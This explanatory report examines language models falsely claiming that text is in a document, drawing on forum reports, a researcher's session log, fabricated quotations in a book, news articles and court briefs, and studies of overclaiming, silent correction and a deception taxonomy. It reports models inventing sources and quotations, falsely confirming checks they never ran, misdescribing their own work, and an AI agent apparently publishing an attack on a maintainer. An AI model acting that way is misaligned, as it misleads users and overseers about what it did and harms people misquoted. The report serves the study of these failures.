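# False verification claims: when a language model says text is in a document and it is not

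## What a false verification claim is and how it differs from a factual error

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People use these models to edit, quote, check and review documents, and the replies often include remarks about the document, such as that a sentence is already in it, that a quotation comes from it word for word, or that the model has read all of it. A remark of this kind is a false verification claim if it implies that a check took place and if the document or the record of what the model did contradicts it.

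In a post on OpenAI's community forum titled *GPT inserted false content + invented source during editing task*, a user described editing a structured text with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The user asked it to insert reflections during or after a handshake with a certain person. The model added a line of dialogue that had not been in the document, then told the user that the line was already there. When the user objected, the model cited a reference file as the line's source, though the user had never supplied such a file. After more questioning, it replied that it had made up both the line and the file.

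This is one unverified user report. The post includes neither the document nor the conversation, and its explanation of the cause (that the words "handshake with" triggered a habit of writing a title and a name) is the user's own guess. The case is still useful because its two mistakes are easy to tell apart. The user had asked for an insertion, so adding an unwanted line was an ordinary editing error. Saying that the line was already there was a false claim about the text, which anyone with the document could have checked.

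Newer models do this too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a session from September 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from a researcher's result files but also falsely described what one script in the project did. It then ranked the attacks a hostile reviewer might make, based on a study design it had not checked against the files. It wrote all of this in the same tone. The researcher noticed that the model's account of the experiment was inconsistent, and only a check of the source documents settled the matter. This too is one person's account of one session, though it includes line numbers and timestamps from the log.

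### How a document reaches a model

Unlike a colleague who is handed a report, a model may not have all of it. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for ordinary users, lists three sources for an answer: what the model absorbed in training, what the conversation contains, and what the model looks up with a tool. The conversation sits in the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The windows of Anthropic's flagship models hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

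Even a large context window may not contain the whole document. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the product extracts the text from an uploaded file and places up to the first 110,000 tokens in the window, which is roughly 170 pages by OpenAI's conversion. The rest goes only into a search index, from which the product fetches passages that seem relevant to the question. OpenAI's GPT-series models run one search per prompt. Pictures inside a Word file or a slide deck never reach the model. OpenAI warns that these details change, and its *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* adds that what the product can do with a file depends on the file's contents, the chosen model and the available tools. In a long conversation, when the window nears its limit, the application may ask the model to summarize everything so far and continue from the summary. Anthropic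 notes that this step may drop details, and the exact wording of a clause is the kind of detail a summary tends to lose.

Suppose the user asks whether a certain line is in the document. Unless the model runs a search tool, it generates the answer like any other text, word by word, based on its training and the text in its context window. The answer may well be right, but no step in this process checks for an exact match between the line and the document's text.

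A model can call on software that checks whether text is in a file by comparing characters. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes a tool that Claude uses to change files. To replace a passage, the model sends the new text along with the old text, which must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation. If the file contains no such passage, the manual tells developers to return an error, "No match found for replacement". If the passage occurs three times, the error should include a request for more context. The edit goes through only if there is a single match. Afterwards the model writes the user an explanation of what it found and changed. The tool's result comes from comparing characters, but the model's explanation comes from text prediction, and the user of a finished product may see only the explanation.

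In this report, the source document is the text the user supplied or pointed to. A presence claim is a statement that certain words or content are in it ("the contract has a termination clause"). A verification claim implies that a check took place ("I checked, and the clause is there"). An edit report is the model's account of what it changed. One sentence can be several of these. "That line is already there" is a presence claim, but most readers would also take it as a verification claim, since nobody would say it about a text they had not looked at.

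A verification claim can therefore be false even when the presence claim inside it is true. If the model opened nothing, "I checked, and the clause is there" is false even if the clause is there. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave Qwen3-32B small tables in which one decisive value was missing. The instructions forbade assumptions, and a single tool call would have supplied the value. In one experiment with 64 such tables, the model gave a definite answer without support in 21 cases, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident. In a larger run, the same model did this in 33 of 512 responses, while a second model, Gemma 4, made the tool call every time. The experiments used artificial tables and two fixed setups, so the rates are of little use to an editor, but they do show that a correct answer is not evidence of a check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier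 LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an overclaim by whether the agent did the reported work, regardless of whether the work was any good.

### Faithful to the document, true of the world

Researchers who study made-up model output, usually called hallucination, distinguish between factuality and faithfulness. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) defines a factuality hallucination as output that diverges from verifiable facts about the world, and a faithfulness hallucination as output that contradicts, ignores or fabricates information relative to the text the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers use several slightly different schemes, which overlap. The same basic distinction underlies them.

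In this example, a bridge opened in 1932, but a source document gives the year as 1934. A model can make four kinds of statement about when the bridge opened.

| | The date is right for the bridge | The date is wrong for the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| **The document supports it** | "According to the document, the bridge opened in the 1930s." | "According to the document, the bridge opened in 1934." |
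| **The document does not support it** | "According to the document, the bridge opened in 1932." | "According to the document, the bridge opened in 1935." |

The error in the lower left cell is the easiest to miss. A reader who knows the bridge will accept 1932, and so will a fact-checker with an encyclopedia. But it is still a false statement about the document, and if the task was to find errors in the document, it has hidden one.

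The wording in the table follows a test from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They count a statement *s* as attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". They deliberately avoid judging whether *s* is a fact, and they treat whether *P* deserves trust as a separate question.

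Older systems rarely produced output in the lower left cell, where a statement is true but not in the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined single-sentence summaries and found made-up content in more than 70% of them. Most of this content consisted of additions that a reader could not infer from the article, and over 90% of those additions were also factually wrong. An outside fact-check therefore had a fair chance of catching a summary that strayed from its source.

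Models that know more are more likely to attribute to a document something that is generally held to be true but that the document doesn't say. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents. The two documents in each pair shared a template and differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models generally hold to be true in one and conflicted with it in the other. The researchers asked 22 model versions for summaries, which another language model labelled. When the request was plain, every aligned model (one with further training in safe and helpful behavior) was less faithful to the conflicting documents than to the agreeing ones, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported 66.7% of the conflicting documents as written.

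For that last figure, the study counted any departure from the source as unfaithful, including a refusal to summarize, which misleads nobody about what the document contains. The dangerous outcome is what Zahraei and colleagues call silent inversion, where the summary states the opposite of the source's claim without indicating the change. Claude Sonnet tended to refuse and inverted only 1.3% of the time. One version of the open model Tulu-3 70B silently inverted 46.9% of the conflicting documents on safety-related subjects.

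A model can meet both standards. Zahraei and colleagues accept a summary that reports the claim as written and adds a clearly separate disclaimer. In the bridge example, the model could report the document's date of 1934 and then note separately that the bridge opened in 1932.

### Why it is not just another factual error

A reader can check whether a document gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened by looking at the document, even if they have never heard of the bridge. Checking whether the bridge actually opened in 1932 requires archives, which may disagree. Software can often do the first check in a fraction of a second with a string match, which is a search for an exact sequence of characters. False presence claims about exact words are therefore among the easiest model errors to catch, and there is little excuse for not checking them.

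People do take such claims on trust, partly because the claim itself removes the reason to check. An editor who sees an unfamiliar line in a draft returned by a model would normally open the original or run a diff, which lists every difference between two versions. If the draft comes with a note that the line was already there, the editor no longer seems to need to do either. A factual error, such as a wrong date in a summary, doesn't discourage checking in this way. An editor who believes the note is left with both a stray line and a wrong belief about who wrote it. The user in the GPT-4o case remarked that the error would have gone unnoticed without a personal double-check, which seems right, since nothing else in that workflow compared the two texts.

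### Invented references, paraphrase and lies

Inventing a reference is a similar error. In another forum post, *[CRITICAL] False Citation of Nonexistent Article + Fabricated Expert Quote Hallucinations*, a user reported that ChatGPT had quoted a Harvard linguist from a Vox article when neither the linguist nor the article existed. When asked whether the quotation was real, ChatGPT at first confirmed it and reversed itself only after a web check. The false confirmation did the same damage as "already there" did in the GPT-4o case. But the user had no document that could have exposed the error, because checking whether an article or expert exists requires a search, which may be inconclusive.

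In *Constantly invents facts which are not in source material*, a user supplied textbook excerpts for a lecture outline and asked for quotations from them. The user told the model not to invent quotes and warned that they would search the text for every one. The user reported that the model invented quotes anyway. Here the source was real and available, so each quotation was a presence claim that a string match could test. The "reference file" in the GPT-4o case is intermediate. The model invented the file but presented it as material the user had provided, and the user's list of uploads was enough to refute that.

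A loose paraphrase is a lesser fault than a false verification claim. A model that writes "the author has doubts about the budget" when the author called the budget "optimistic" may have overstated the point, but it has not claimed that the word "doubts" appears in the document. If the model puts the same phrase in quotation marks, it falsely claims that the document contains those words.

To lie, in the ordinary sense, is to say something you believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. Users who notice that a model has said something false often call it a lie. Anthropic acknowledges that made-up information can feel like an attempt to deceive, but attributes most incorrect output to missing, incorrect or low-quality context. Whether a given false statement was a lie depends on facts about the model that the user cannot inspect.

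The definition of a false verification claim therefore leaves intent out. An editor can check the claim against the document or the log without knowing what produced it. Asking the model why it made the claim does not help much either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports that Claude Fable 5, when confronted with its false description of the script, replied that these were "statements I invented to sound complete". The model generated this apparent confession in response to an accusation, by the same process that had generated the false description, so it deserves about as little trust as that description did.

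### Where the 2026 taxonomy of deception puts these claims

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a classification of deception that covers false verification claims. It defines deception by its effect: a model deceives when its outputs systematically lead people into false beliefs or keep them there. The definition leaves out intent to avoid unresolved questions about whether machines have minds. The paper then sorts cases by how goal-directed the behavior is, by what the model misrepresents, and by whether the mechanism is fabrication, omission, or "pragmatic distortion" (a technically true statement that misleads).

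In this classification, "that line is already there" is a fabrication about attribution and provenance, the same category as invented quotes and citations. Shi and colleagues put false reports of tool use, including made-up results, under declared capabilities, so "I searched the file" belongs there when the model ran no search. Omission covers the case where a user asks what a particular source contains on a topic, the model answers from its training, and the user assumes it consulted the source, though it never claimed to. Whether that counts as a verification claim depends on how strongly the answer implies a check, and reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the line.

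The scale of goal-directedness runs from behavioral deception, a side effect of training, to strategic deception, where the system selects the misleading output because it serves an objective. To call a case strategic, Shi and colleagues require evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output for that reason. The GPT-4o post contains nothing close to this evidence. Both kinds of deception can produce the same false sentence, so the sentence alone can't show which kind occurred. The distinction matters to developers, who would repair a side effect by changing training signals but would have to constrain the objectives of a system that misleads on purpose.

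The word "deception" fits somewhat awkwardly here because in ordinary English it accuses someone. The definition also requires outputs that *systematically* mislead, and a single remark about a line of dialogue is at most one instance of a pattern that someone would have to measure, which few have tried to do. Of the 50 benchmarks (standard tests) that Shi and colleagues surveyed, 21 cover claims about the world and three cover attribution and provenance.

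### Borderline cases

The most trivial disputes over whether a quote is in a document come from punctuation. A model may quote a sentence with straight quotation marks where the file has curly ones, or join a word that the file hyphenates across a line break. A strict string search then finds no match, even though a human reader would say the sentence is there. For most editing the reader is right, and it makes sense to normalize these differences before searching. But a comma in a contract can change who owes what to whom, so a difference there matters.

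Paraphrases are harder to check, because a document can support a statement without containing any of its words. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage with George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes their "according to" test, although a search for "25 years old" would not find it. In another example, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement gives 558 minutes for the trilogy. The sum is correct, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times refer to the theatrical editions. If a model reports that "the document puts the total at 558 minutes", the claim is defensible as a description of the content but false if taken to mean that the figure appears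 in the text. A claim should be checked against the document's exact wording when it uses quotation marks or a phrase such as "that line".

Sometimes text in a document never reaches the model. If a Word file contains a scanned table as a picture and the product extracts only text, the model may say "the document contains no such figure." That honestly describes what was in the context window, but it is false of the source document, which is what the user asked about.

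Whether a verification claim is true can depend on which version of the document it refers to. A sentence may be missing from the draft that the user supplied but present in last week's, and if both are in the conversation, the model may have had a good basis for its claim. Whoever judges the claim has to decide first which version counts as the source document. This is harder during editing, because the model is changing the text while commenting on it. In the GPT-4o case, "the line is in your document" would have become true as soon as the user saved the edited file. But the word "already" ties the claim to the version before the edit, which, by the user's account, did not contain the line.

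## What goes wrong in editing work when nobody checks the claim

A person who edits with a model gets back a changed document and keeps working in it, assuming that whatever they didn't ask to change has stayed the same. A writer who asks a model to tighten a chapter, for example, doesn't plan to reread the quotations, because they were correct before the request. But when a model returns the whole chapter, rather than replacing one passage through a tool, it generates every word again, including the quotations. It may well reproduce them perfectly. If it doesn't, the error is in text the writer had no reason to reread.

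The next round of edits starts from the altered version. If a quotation changed in the second draft, a diff between the third and fourth won't show the error, since both contain the same wrong words. Even a complete set of drafts only shows when the wording changed. To find out whether the quotation is right, somebody has to open the book or transcript it came from. Meanwhile, the writer may have added a sentence to introduce the quotation and a paragraph that argues from it.

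In the Claude Fable 5 session described earlier, the researcher Luis Sánchez was preparing a paper with the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model work on files. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, the model falsely told him at 23:52 that a certain script generated the experiment's hardest questions, the ones that require several linked look-ups. It also said the paper had no way to test such questions, although it did. Fifteen minutes later, the model gave its ranking of a hostile reviewer's attacks. It withdrew all three claims at 00:43, 51 minutes after making the first.

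Sánchez was checking claims about his own experiment, so he had much more to go on than someone who had just inherited the project. He reports no sign that an overlong conversation had degraded the model's output. His paper argues that every claim needs a traceable source, but only reviewers can ask to see the transcript. The log is good evidence that a recent model can make false verification claims, but not much evidence of anything broader.

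Most published writing passes through several people, each relying on the previous person's checks. A copy editor takes quotation marks in a manuscript to mean that somebody copied the words from a source, and can't tell from the page if a model generated them instead.

### The Future of Truth

In May 2026 an imprint of BenBella Books published *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about what AI does to truth. Five days later, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of a quotation the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Times report, also available as the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, identified more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections the newspaper reviewed. Many of the book's other quotations were accurate.

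The bad quotations were wrong in different ways. Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, said she had never said the words the book attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her book *How Emotions Are Made* weren't in it, and that they were also wrong, because she doesn't think emotions are reactions. Meredith Broussard of New York University had said the words attributed to her, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book Rosenbaum cited. The first half of one quotation from Lee McIntyre, a researcher at Boston University, was genuine, but he didn't recognize the second half. He didn't object to the ideas, and thought the sentence would have been fine as a description of his work without the quotation marks.

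An expert on McIntyre's work could have read that sentence and approved it. Someone who searched the web for Broussard's words might have found the real interview and been reassured. Searching the source that the book named would have exposed both errors.

Rosenbaum admitted the errors to the Times within a day or so, took responsibility, and said that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in researching, writing and editing the book, as its acknowledgments disclosed. In October he published a longer account, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026), in which he reported that 26 quotations did not hold up. The book had more than 400 citations and went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and the editors and proofreaders challenged citations along the way. The made-up material he found early on, such as web links that led nowhere, was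 easy to catch. But during 15 months of human editing, he writes, the AI also "fixed" some quotations that "it felt it could improve".

It is well established that the book attributed words to people who hadn't said them, or hadn't said them in the place cited. The people concerned confirmed it, and Rosenbaum agrees. The figure of 26 and the numbers of rounds and changes are his own counts, but he has no obvious motive to exaggerate them.

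His explanation of how the errors got in is less certain. If a model "fixed" a correct quotation, an earlier draft must have contained the correct version, and comparing that draft with the next would show the change. The findings in the Miami Herald don't establish this for any of the quotations. Rosenbaum also used models for research, so a false quotation could equally have been in the manuscript from the start. McIntyre's half-genuine sentence is roughly what one would expect if a model had polished or extended a real quotation. Barrett's two quotations are harder to explain that way because they express views she rejects. Rosenbaum quotes Swisher correctly in the new edition, so a real quotation existed, but that doesn't show that an earlier draft contained it. The book and its errors can't show what the AI "felt".

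It is easier to understand how the errors got past five rounds of editing. Rosenbaum writes that the obvious errors were caught, while some of those that read cleanly survived. That is plausible, since an editor notices what looks wrong on the page, and an invented quotation that suits the argument looks fine. Tracked changes don't help much either, because a reworded quotation looks like one more stylistic improvement among 4,000 changes, and a quotation that was false in the first draft produces no tracked change at all. Even that much editing doesn't show that anyone compared the words attributed to Barrett with Barrett's book.

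### When the writer had the source

Rosenbaum's errors came from a four-year project with hundreds of sources. The technology news site Ars Technica made the same kind of error with a single blog post as its source. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* describes the post as a couple of pages long.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, which then apparently published an attack on him. On February 13, 2026, Ars Technica ran an article about the affair that cited his blog and quoted sentences that weren't in it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one of them, about how hard it will become to trace the boundary between human intent and machine output. Ars Technica withdrew the article the same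 day.

In a statement that Aftermath reprints, Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, said he was adding material from the blog post to an existing draft and wanted a list of verbatim extracts. He first tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code, which refused to process the post because it described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. ChatGPT gave him a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words and put in his notes. He had a fever and was in a hurry, and he didn't check the notes against the blog post. He said his co-author had trusted him to provide accurate quotes. Ars Technica later dismissed him, as Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

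Before Edwards's statement appeared, Shambaugh had guessed at a different explanation in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. His site blocks AI programs from reading it, so he thought the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations and it had made some up when it couldn't open the page. Edwards's version deserves more weight because he used the chatbot himself. It is also more worrying for editors, because it would mean the model produced false quotations even when it had the full text. But his statement leaves open whether ChatGPT presented its wording as quotation. If it offered a summary and Edwards, who had a fever, mistook that for an extract, the model made no false claim about the text, and the error was entirely his.

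A similar doubt applies to a case at the European publisher Mediahuis. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, was a fellow in journalism and society at the company and wrote a newsletter on the subject. In March 2026, NRC reported that 15 of 53 pieces contained dozens of fabricated quotations. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that NRC could not find the words in the news articles and studies Vandermeersch had cited, and that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never said them. Mediahuis suspended him. *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph had also run some of the pieces and took them down.

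In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch (2026) gives an explanation much like Edwards's. He used ChatGPT, Perplexity and "Google Notebook" to summarize reports, then wrote from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate. Words he should have presented as paraphrase ended up as quotations. He also admits that he knew for some time that certain quotations were wrong and did not correct them.

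This explanation doesn't work for at least some of the quotations, because there was no original statement to paraphrase. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) is by one of eight experts whom Vandermeersch had quoted from a special issue of the magazine. According to the article, none of the eight appeared in the issue, and the reporter who investigated couldn't find their quotations anywhere else. Either a tool invented the quotations while summarizing the real issue, or it never had the issue's text, and only his conversations with the tools could show which.

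*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a smaller case that the researcher caught in time. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change with community groups in Manchester and Bristol. The summary stated that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study didn't measure memory and the figure appears nowhere in the paper. Illingworth noticed the error only because the paper was his own. The same uncertainty applies here, because he doesn't say whether he had attached the paper or only named it, and a model given only a title has no text to summarize. He adds that such inventions have since become much rarer in his use, but that people stop looking for mistakes when there are fewer of them.

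Swisher, Shambaugh, Illingworth and Sánchez could recognize a false statement because it concerned their own words or work. Publication also put the false quotations in front of the people they misrepresented. Someone who edits an internal report, or a summary of interviews that only the interviewer has read, can't count on such a reader to catch the error.

### Fabricated quotations in court

A well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had supplied were real. ChatGPT answered that they were and that he could find them in legal databases. They didn't exist, and the judge fined the lawyers. The case is now mainly of historical interest because ChatGPT was then running on an early model that had no database to search.

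A California appeal from September 2025, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, is closer to ordinary editing. Mixon reports in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the plaintiff's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used ChatGPT to "enhance" his brief and then ran the result through Claude, Gemini and Grok. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from court cases were fabricated.

Most of the cases cited in the brief were real, so the quotations were easy to check. APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025) reprints the court's opinion, which goes through several of them. The brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on the policy against repeated motions for summary judgment (a request to decide a case without a trial), but *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment. The brief also attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to *Heckert*, and the court noted that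 neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that case. The court's check amounts to a text search, which anyone involved could have run before filing.

The court found that Mostafavi hadn't read the cases that the tools cited. The opposing lawyers also missed the fabrications, and the court denied them fees, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison reports in *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025). Using three extra models did not replace reading the opinions. A checker that has only the brief can judge whether a quotation sounds like something a court would write, as these did, but not whether it appears in the opinion. The court fined Mostafavi $10,000 and published its opinion as a warning.

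### How often it happens

Cases like these show that false statements about sources reach print and court, and how they get there, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The 15 bad pieces out of 53 come from one writer during one period of enthusiasm, and the 21 bad quotations out of 23 come from one brief. Nobody has counted the AI-assisted chapters and briefs whose quotations were all correct, because correct quotations don't get reported, and this makes the problem look more common than it is. Nor has anyone counted the false quotations that are still in print because the person quoted never read them, which makes it look rarer. There is no reason to think these two gaps cancel out.

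Measuring how often errors occur requires choosing the tasks beforehand and checking every answer, including the good ones. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, did this on a small scale for newsroom work. They collected 300 documents about the attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They wrote five queries, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to point-by-point questions about particular court cases, and put each to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them (and presumably the "Google Notebook" that Vandermeersch used). They tested each tool with 10, 100 and all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, whose upload limit ruled out the full set. One of the researchers then compared the answers with the documents,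 sentence by sentence.

| Tool (tested July–August 2025) | Answers checked | Answers with at least one unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| All | 40 | 12 (30%) |

The paper's results section reverses the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but ChatGPT had only ten answers, and the percentages are the same either way.

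Hagar and colleagues conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt, but 40 answers are too few to support that. Gemini and NotebookLM differ by four answers, which could easily be due to chance. NotebookLM's citations may help, but only if the reader opens them. The researchers call their own findings directional. The study covered one topic, one person did the checking, and the companies have since replaced these models with much stronger ones. The 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a current model will do with a contract or a book chapter. It also includes every kind of unsupported statement, not just false quotations, which other researchers have measured separately.

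Gemini answers that contained errors had four on average, and faulty NotebookLM answers had three, so an editor who finds one error in an answer has good reason to check the rest. The number of documents does not fully explain the errors. ChatGPT and Gemini made errors on the most specific query at every set size tested, including the set of ten, even though the researchers had included the two documents it concerned in every set.

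Several of the errors were fabricated quotations, which a string match would catch, but most were subtler. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in the text indicated that, or stated a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as fact. In one answer, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited. Hagar and colleagues rated about half of the errors as moderate, meaning false but plausible, and another 14% as alarming. An editor who searched the documents for the names and figures in such an answer would often find them all, because the tools mostly got those right. The editor would have to read the passage about the hearing to notice that the answer had dropped the attribution to the senator.

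## Why models say a text contains what it does not

The GPT-4o post doesn't show why the model wrote that the line was already there. Several explanations fit, and more than one may apply, but some have better evidence than others. Researchers have run controlled experiments on how models copy text and how often they replace a source's facts with better-known ones. The idea that a model mistakes its own writing for the user's rests mainly on anecdotes.

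### When copying fails

A language model does not search a document the way a word processor does, but some of its parts do something similar. As the model generates each token, components called attention heads spread weight over the earlier text and pass on information from the places with the most weight. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that act as copyists. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text, asked a question that only this sentence answered, and recorded where each head put its weight while the model replied. A head earned credit for a token if it put most weight on a token in the hidden sentence and the model was generating that same token. Its score was the share of the sentence it copied in this way:

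retrieval score = tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied ÷ all tokens in the hidden sentence

An attention head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token sentence would score 0.9. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests on each model, using four families of open models, and only 3% to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1. When they switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of all heads, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50. Switching off 50 random heads lowered the scores much less.

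One hidden sentence said the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some of the copying heads turned off, the model still mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With all of them off, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. That answer is fluent and sensible, and nothing in it suggests that the lookup failed. A model that cannot find the passage keeps predicting plausible words, whereas a broken search in a word processor returns an error or no results.

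Intact models sometimes failed too. When they invented an answer, the copying heads had put most of their attention on the first token of the input, which carries little information. In other cases the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage, so the model reported something that was in the text but did not answer the question.

The switching-off experiments are good evidence that these heads are needed for accurate copying in the models tested. They are weaker evidence that inactive heads cause everyday mistakes, because in an intact model the inactivity could be a symptom of some other fault. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are also far worse than current ones at handling long texts. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) gave examples of models with disabled retrieval heads losing track of names, formatting instructions and their own reasoning partway through an answer.

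*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the retrieval score counts only word-for-word copying, so it can miss heads that find a passage in order to paraphrase it or reason about it. This matters for presence claims because they require no copying. A model can write "Yes, that line is already there" whether or not any head has found the line. If the line is missing, there is no passage for a head to find, and a test called AbsenceBench measures this difficulty.

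### Background knowledge that overrides the page

A model can often answer a question about a document's subject without using the document. When Wu and colleagues disabled the copying heads of one model, its scores on questions it could answer from memory hardly changed. If the document agrees with what the model learned in training, the answer is the same whichever source the model used. To tell which one it used, researchers have to put false information in the document.

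*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student essay that calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A teacher asks a model to summarize the essay, and the summary describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. Because the summary corrects the student's mistake, the teacher doesn't find out about it.

To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names of people, places and other things with wrong ones. One method added random noise to the numbers that represent a name inside an older language model and took the nearest word in its vocabulary, which might turn Einstein into Bohr. The other asked a language model for a believable substitute of the same type and similar length. The researchers asked eight models from OpenAI and Meta to summarize the altered texts,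 or to rephrase them while preserving their meaning. Software counted a silent correction whenever the original name appeared in the output and the planted one did not.

Across the eight models, silent corrections ranged from 0.45% to 10.5% of the planted names. These figures look low partly because many names, right or wrong, never appear in the output. The last column divides the silent corrections by only the names that did appear, in either form, and the GPT-4o results show how much difference this makes.

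| GPT-4o's task | How the wrong name was chosen | Silently corrected | Left out altogether | Silently corrected, of names that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | Random noise | 5.4% | 83.3% | 32% |
| Summarize | Believable substitute | 2.1% | 78.3% | 10% |
| Rephrase | Random noise | 10.5% | 46.3% | 20% |
| Rephrase | Believable substitute | 2.3% | 44.0% | 4% |

The rows with believable substitutes are probably a better guide to how models behave when editing. The noise method replaces a name of several words with a single vocabulary item, so some of its replacements may look like typing errors, which a model might reasonably correct. A believable wrong name is closer to the mistakes people make in drafts. Even with these names, GPT-4o corrected about one in ten of the planted names it mentioned in its summaries, without telling the user.

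Li and colleagues also found that when GPT-4o summarized a text, it corrected names from the first quarter far more often than names from the last quarter (11.8% against 1.0%, with the noise method). They suggest that models may give more weight to early text, or that Wikipedia articles put the important names first. The second explanation seems to account for most of the gap, since summaries leave out most late names. When GPT-4o rephrased the whole text, the rates were much closer, at 18.0% and 13.7%.

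Some of the corrections may come from elsewhere in the text rather than from background knowledge. The paper is not entirely clear on whether later mentions of an altered name kept their original form, but if they did, a model could have taken the right name from them. Li and colleagues checked this by excluding names that occurred more than once. For believable substitutes in the first quarter of a text, GPT-4o's rate of silent correction in summaries then fell from 4.4% to 1.7%. Part of that drop arises because a summary is less likely to mention a name that occurs only once, but the drop is still a reason to treat the higher figures as upper estimates.

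Larger models generally corrected more than smaller ones from the same family, which fits the explanation, because larger models store more knowledge. But o4-mini, a small reasoning model, had the highest rate in the noise-method summaries, at 7.7%. All eight models are now old, but in the work described earlier, Zahraei and colleagues found the same kind of tendency in newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

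A silent correction turns into a false verification claim when the user asks about the text. If an editor asks about the year in the bridge example, a model that relies on its training may answer that it checked and the document contains 1932. Instructing the model to use only the given text, and not its own knowledge, cut silent corrections by roughly half in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

### The model's own words in the conversation

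The context window holds the model's replies as well as the user's document. By the time the user asked about the extra line, the window probably contained both the original text and GPT-4o's edited version, which included the line. If GPT-4o checked the edited version instead of the original, it would have found the line.

Indirect evidence suggests that models read their own output in much the same way as they read a document. Wu and colleagues found that disabling the copying heads seriously impaired step-by-step problem solving, in which a model has to keep referring back to the question and to what it has already written. The same heads therefore seem to retrieve text from both documents and the model's own output. This is normally useful, because a model has to build on its previous sentences to write a coherent reply. But it also means that the model can reuse a sentence it invented,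 and it has to work out who wrote that sentence from where it appears in the conversation.

Checking what a text contains is harder in long sessions. Once the earlier conversation has been summarized, the model may have only its own paraphrase of a passage, and rereading a mistaken paraphrase won't reveal the mistake.

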